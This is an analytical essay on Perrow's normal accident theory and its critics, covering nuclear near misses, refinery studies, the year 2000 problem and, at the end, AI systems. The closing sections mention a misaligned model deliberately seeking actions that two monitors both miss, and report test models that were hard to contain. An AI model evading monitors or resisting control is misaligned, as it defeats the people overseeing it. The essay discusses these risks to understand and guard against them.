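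Backups can also make people careless. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second seal behind the first in its rocket joints, and managers believed it would hold if the first failed in the cold, but both failed. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan asked whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. He was concerned with this kind of overconfidence, with shared causes of failure, and with guards who leave the work to each other. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a site with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that these arguments call for careful thought about numbers but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, as Sagan had acknowledged.

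Leveson and colleagues object more broadly that redundancy is one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, though they agree that backups add complexity and don't protect against design mistakes. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, loosen the coupling, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. They also don't have to foresee every accident. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink.

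This is a good answer to the claim that every attempt to make a complex system safer also makes it more complex. Thule is an example, since an unarmed plane could presumably have watched the radar just as well. Sagan would reply that organizations don't choose backups for safety alone. A new backup can bring a unit more money and independence, and after an accident it lets leaders show that they are doing something. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of warning partly so that it could control the warning.

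### False warnings and slow learning

After the crash at Thule, civilian officials canceled the airborne alert program, but the Strategic Air Command kept plans to fly nuclear-armed bombers over the radar there in future crises. Sagan found several similar cases in which an organization survived a dangerous event and changed little.

On October 28, 1962, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When no explosion occurred, officers discovered that a radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack.

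On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland all showed a massive Soviet strike. Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. By his account, as related by the Arms Control Association, he was one minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Attack simulation software had somehow fed into the live warning system. The National Security Archive has published documents on further false warnings in 1980, including some caused by worn-out computer chips.

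The 1962 and 1979 alarms had different technical causes, so fixing the first would not necessarily have prevented the second. But the 1962 alarm had already given NORAD a reason to keep simulated attacks clearly separate from real warnings. The failure to learn was clearer in October 1973, when US forces went on alert during the Arab-Israeli war. Sagan found that commanders had not changed the relevant procedures since the Cuban crisis and repeated many of the same risky operations.

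Sagan added politics to Perrow's account of complexity and coupling. He also put more emphasis on the limits of what organizations can work out. People in a large organization cannot examine every possibility, so they rely on routines, settle for the first acceptable option and look for problems where experience has led them to expect some. A missile test can stay on the schedule during a crisis because nobody has the job of asking whether it should.

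The people in an organization also want different things. Some leaders put safety first, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own careers. In the nuclear forces, even the official demands conflicted, a problem Sagan called the "always/never dilemma", using a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Sagan explained, in a passage Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that political leaders wanted forces that could always destroy their targets at a moment's notice and would never have a serious accident. Forces that must be ready to strike within minutes will be tightly coupled, whatever their commanders think about safety.

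Sagan also argued that blame stops organizations from learning. Leaders have good reason to blame a low-level operator for an accident, because this clears the leaders and firing someone usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting mistakes. After the crisis, investigators looked into what had happened at Malmstrom, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out what the officers had done. A strong culture, which Weick had offered as a source of reliability, can make such cover-ups more likely if it teaches people to protect the organization's reputation and distrust outsiders.

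Sailors on the aircraft carriers could stop a flight without fear of punishment, which suggests that organizations can do better. But everyone can see a sailor halt a landing, whereas the officers at Malmstrom had broken the rules and had a reason to hide what they had done.

### The 1994 exchange

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* carried a debate about Sagan's book. Perrow was delighted with the book. In his article, "The limits of safety: the enhancement of a theory of accidents", he wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

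Hopkins argued that bringing in group interests and power replaces Perrow's theory instead of expanding it. He has a point about Malmstrom, because people can hide their mistakes in any organization, however simple its technology. The danger at Thule is harder to explain without complexity, since it came from an unexpected connection between a bomber and the warning system it was checking.

La Porte, of the Berkeley group, objected in his response, "A Strawman Speaks Up", that Sagan had turned the group's work into a rival theory that it had never proposed. In a rejoinder to Perrow, La Porte and Rochlin treated the two approaches as complementary. Sagan's response, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", again stressed the conflicts of interest that he thought the Berkeley research had neglected.

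La Porte's complaint has some truth, since the group had never claimed to refute Perrow. Bourrier credits Sagan with being the first to present the two bodies of work as competing and to call one "optimistic" and the other "pessimistic". But she doubts that he invented the controversy, because the group had already argued with Perrow in its papers and set out to build a different framework. She adds that the Berkeley project would probably have been less well known without Sagan's book.

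The near misses in the nuclear forces count against the general belief that strict discipline, plentiful backups and leaders who care about safety are enough to prevent accidents. If La Porte is right, though, they do not refute the Berkeley fieldwork, which covered other organizations.

### Luck or good defenses

Sagan saw a "Catch-22" in his evidence. Each near miss showed that something had gone wrong, but also that something had stopped it from getting worse, so the more near misses he found, the more often the safeguards had apparently worked. Leveson and colleagues likewise note that his cases can be read as a story of very lucky people or of very robust defenses.

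Safety measures worked in only some of these events. In 1961 the bomber over Thule did the job the Strategic Air Command had given it, which was a success for redundancy. The design of the bombs helped prevent a nuclear explosion at Thule in 1968. The commander's phone call at Volk Field was more than luck, though it was not part of any safety device. No defense stopped the launch at Vandenberg. The false report about Tampa lasted until the missile should have landed, so the warning system did not catch the error in time.

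Sagan concluded that the military had performed "with less success than we knew" but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He blamed the problems he found on the inherent limits of organizations rather than on incompetence in the nuclear commands.

Sagan's cases make it hard to believe that the clean record came from good defenses alone. They cannot show how close the world came to nuclear war, because nobody knows how Soviet or American leaders would have reacted if one of these events had gone further. The files may also leave out some of the worst incidents. Sagan learned about Malmstrom despite an attempt to hide it, and other such attempts may have succeeded.

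## Tests on new cases: accident counts, the year 2000 problem and AI

In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote in full, Perrow admitted that he might have placed some systems on his chart based on "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" in them. He might have reasoned, for example, that air traffic control had few accidents and so "must" not be very complex and tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. The chart would then partly restate the accident records it was meant to explain. Perrow saw no way to avoid this with the systems he had already studied. Someone would have to measure complexity and coupling more rigorously and try the scheme on systems outside the book.

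### Accident rates by industry

The simplest test of Perrow's chart is to compare it with accident rates. Leveson and colleagues expected industries in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant to have more accidents than the others, and concluded that they do not. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which Perrow considered loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also cite the high accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing, a category Perrow put in the safest quadrant. But his chart lists chemical plants separately, in the same quadrant as nuclear plants, so this example supports him.

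Mining is not a clear counterexample either, because Perrow's theory predicts system accidents, and he thought most mining accidents were preventable component failures. A fair test would count only system accidents, so someone would have to read each accident report and judge whether the designers could have foreseen what happened.

Leveson and colleagues argue more convincingly that comparing accident rates makes sense only between systems that can do similar kinds of harm. A bakery and a chemical plant both transform materials, but a bakery has no toxic gas to release, however complicated its ovens are.

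Airlines allow a closer like-for-like comparison. Perrow reported in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that the accident rate in Africa was 26 times the US rate, and that 16 percent of the world's airlines had 70 percent of the accidents in 1996. Airlines everywhere fly broadly similar aircraft, so much of this difference probably comes from maintenance, training, airports and regulation. Perrow could reply that most of these crashes were component failure accidents, but an industry's place on the chart is still a poor guide to how safe a particular airline is.

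### Wolf's refineries

Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, compared plants within one industry, where the hazards are similar. His paper *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that researchers had tested the theory very few times since 1984.

Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where pipes join or where operators control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity, which estimated the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Such a number can grow quickly as parts are added. In a simple example that is not Wolf's, ten valves that are each either open or closed have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

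The results favored Perrow. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports that the complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link (p = .01) between a refinery's available resources and its record of accidental releases. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. This fits the Berkeley group's evidence that organizations can create slack, and implies that they can also cut it.

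Perrow welcomed Wolf's work. It is the best answer so far to the charge of circularity, because Wolf measured complexity from the layout of the plants rather than from their accidents. But the largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years. Their owners had added and linked processes over a period longer than any worker could remember, which helps explain where complexity comes from. An old, large refinery also has more pipe to leak, and the pipe has had longer to wear out, so such a refinery could have more releases even if nothing in it ever interacted unexpectedly. Releases and fires can also be component failure accidents, which the theory does not claim to explain. Sammarco adds that the index works only for refineries.

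Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system hard to understand. Thirty-two people used both a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Sammarco also tried fifteen measures of the system's structure, such as the number of separate paths through it, and five were correlated with these judgments. The experiment supports Perrow's account of why operators get confused, but a test of simulated lighting controls cannot show how often confusion leads to disaster.

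### The forecast of 1981

In his 1981 article, Perrow wrote that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island, and he forecast "about sixteen more" in the next five years. He expected US plants to run for a combined 400 years in that time, which works out at one event for every 25 years of reactor operation.

No US power reactor melted down in those five years. But the forecast also covered near accidents, without specifying how close to disaster an event had to come. A count of the later record could therefore be well above or below sixteen, depending on the threshold used.

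Even an exact match would have been weak evidence for the theory. Perrow expected sixteen more because there had been sixteen before, and an engineer who thought all of them were preventable could have made the same forecast.

### The year 2000 problem

The postscript to the 1999 edition took up a more public test, the year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so "99" meant 1999. On January 1, 2000, a computer might read "00" as 1900, and a payroll program could calculate that an employee born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment also kept track of dates. The same mistake could therefore disable a huge number of machines around the world at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

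Perrow wrote that the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, "could be the quintessential Normal Accident" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). He argued that nobody could anticipate every failure to read the date, or how those failures would interact, and that tight coupling might turn them into a cascade. He criticized an electricity industry report that called the industry "ready", because the word meant ready to cope with problems, not to avoid them.

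Perrow was careful to write "could". According to MIT Technology Review's description of the postscript, he thought breakdowns would further vindicate his theory. A quiet New Year would suggest either that the world's systems were less interdependent than people had believed or, more likely, that the preparations had worked. He deserves credit for setting this out beforehand, but a quiet New Year could hardly refute his theory if repairs could explain the lack of breakdowns.

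*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, counted hundreds of computer problems from the date change, none of which caused serious disruption. Medicare payments ran late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and the Hong Kong futures exchange had an outage. The true number was probably higher, since companies and governments had no incentive to report their failures. Thirty-two countries listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

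People who had worked on the problem mostly credited the repairs, on which the United States had spent an estimated $100 billion. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), the White House coordinator, John Koskinen, argued that the quiet date change showed the work had succeeded, not that the danger had been slight. Thomas (2017) recalled helping Heathrow Airport, whose managers said they would have to close the airport if the lifts failed.

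Huber, in *The Bug That Didn't Bark*, took the opposite view, that the predictions had simply been wrong. Some evidence supported him. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 or 3 percent of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had brought the estimate down to 0.001 percent. For every million chips, the number of expected failures fell from at least 20,000 to ten.

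Countries that started their repairs late are not good evidence that the danger was small, because repairs were made there too. Italy did not appoint a coordinator until late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. Yet when he began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby explains in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, a paper from soon after the event, that multinational companies had been working with the utilities and apparently nobody had told the government. Late starters also learned from others which equipment was vulnerable, and could fix only that. In Russia and Ukraine, foreign engineers helped with essential repairs and operators ran some power plants by hand.

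Perrow later wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that widespread repairs had apparently kept the year 2000 problem from causing a worldwide normal accident. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights did fail, but without causing failures elsewhere, and he also concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

The night was unusual, though, because many organizations had shut down equipment and companies had extra staff standing by. According to one report, electricity use fell to a third of normal. When some generating equipment failed, other plants easily made up the difference. All this added slack when it was most needed, so the result is a poor guide to how the same systems would behave on a busy weekday.

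Perrow decided that his theory suited single "hard-wired" systems, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. This limit is sensible, but it means that he had applied the theory to something too large in the postscript.

### From reactors to AI

Perrow listed software failures among the newer candidates for normal accidents. In 2018, researchers applied both sides of the debate to AI. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque and tightly coupled, so errors can cascade before anyone notices them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that when an AI system's mistakes could be catastrophic, the system and the people running it must together work as a high-reliability organization. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David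 Krueger, cited Perrow on how hazardous systems fail and the Berkeley research on how organizations succeed.

Some of these works stretched the theory. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), by Williams and Yampolskiy, holds that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale. Perrow's theory does not imply this, because an enormous assembly line is still linear. The paper is closer to Perrow when it argues that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely. (The phrase "AI as normal technology", the title of a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has nothing to do with Perrow. "Normal" there means ordinary.)

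AI systems have several of the features on Perrow's list. Developers only partly understand why a model behaves as it does, and much of their information is indirect. Many businesses may depend on the same model, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. An AI agent, which acts on its own over many steps, can do a great deal before a person has read the record of its first action.

How tightly coupled an AI system is depends on how people use it. When a model drafts letters, someone has to read them before anything else happens, but an agent with permission to change a company's live software can act without that delay. Developers can add delays and approvals, much as air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, though speed is a large part of what customers pay for.

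The theory fits much less well when the danger is a model that pursues goals its developers did not want. This danger might arise from a single fault, with everything else working as designed. Safety researchers have also anticipated it for years.

Such a model would also undermine safeguards deliberately, unlike a stuck valve. Two monitoring programs might rarely miss the same harmful action by chance, but a model trying to escape notice could search for actions that both miss. Guarding against this is more like protecting a plant against sabotage than against accidents.

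### Loss of control in 2026

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that were hard to contain or control in tests. The description is too general to show whether small failures had combined in a way nobody foresaw, or whether people knew of a weakness and carried on. As with Sagan's near misses, it is also unclear how much the safeguards did to prevent something worse.

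Perrow defined system accidents strictly. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that in a typical one there are no production pressures and "no one did anything seriously wrong". AI companies are under strong pressure to release better models than their competitors, and they have had plenty of warning about loss of control, so many loss-of-control failures would probably count as preventable. But Perrow also thought that production pressure makes small failures more common and gives them more chances to interact, so a company in a hurry can still have a system accident.

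*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws a different lesson from Three Mile Island. It describes a plant whose staff improvised workarounds for minor anomalies for years, until the workarounds became standard practice. The paper presents this explanation as a complement to Perrow's, but the two imply different remedies. A company can stop tolerating workarounds, whereas Perrow believed that even a well-run plant would eventually have an accident.

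A case in Perrow's 1999 edition falls between the two. In 1994, US fighter jets shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather. Scott Snook, of the US Military Academy at West Point, found that each unit involved had drifted from the written procedures in small, practical ways. No single change mattered much, and the system had run safely for over three years. An AI company could drift in the same way if the teams that train, test and release a model each adopted reasonable shortcuts without knowing about the others'.

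The Berkeley research is also difficult to apply to AI companies. Unlike the organizations in those studies, AI companies do not fully understand their technology, and they keep replacing their models. They could still copy some of the carriers' practices, such as letting any employee halt a test without fear of punishment. Deferring to the most experienced person is harder when nobody has much experience with a new model.
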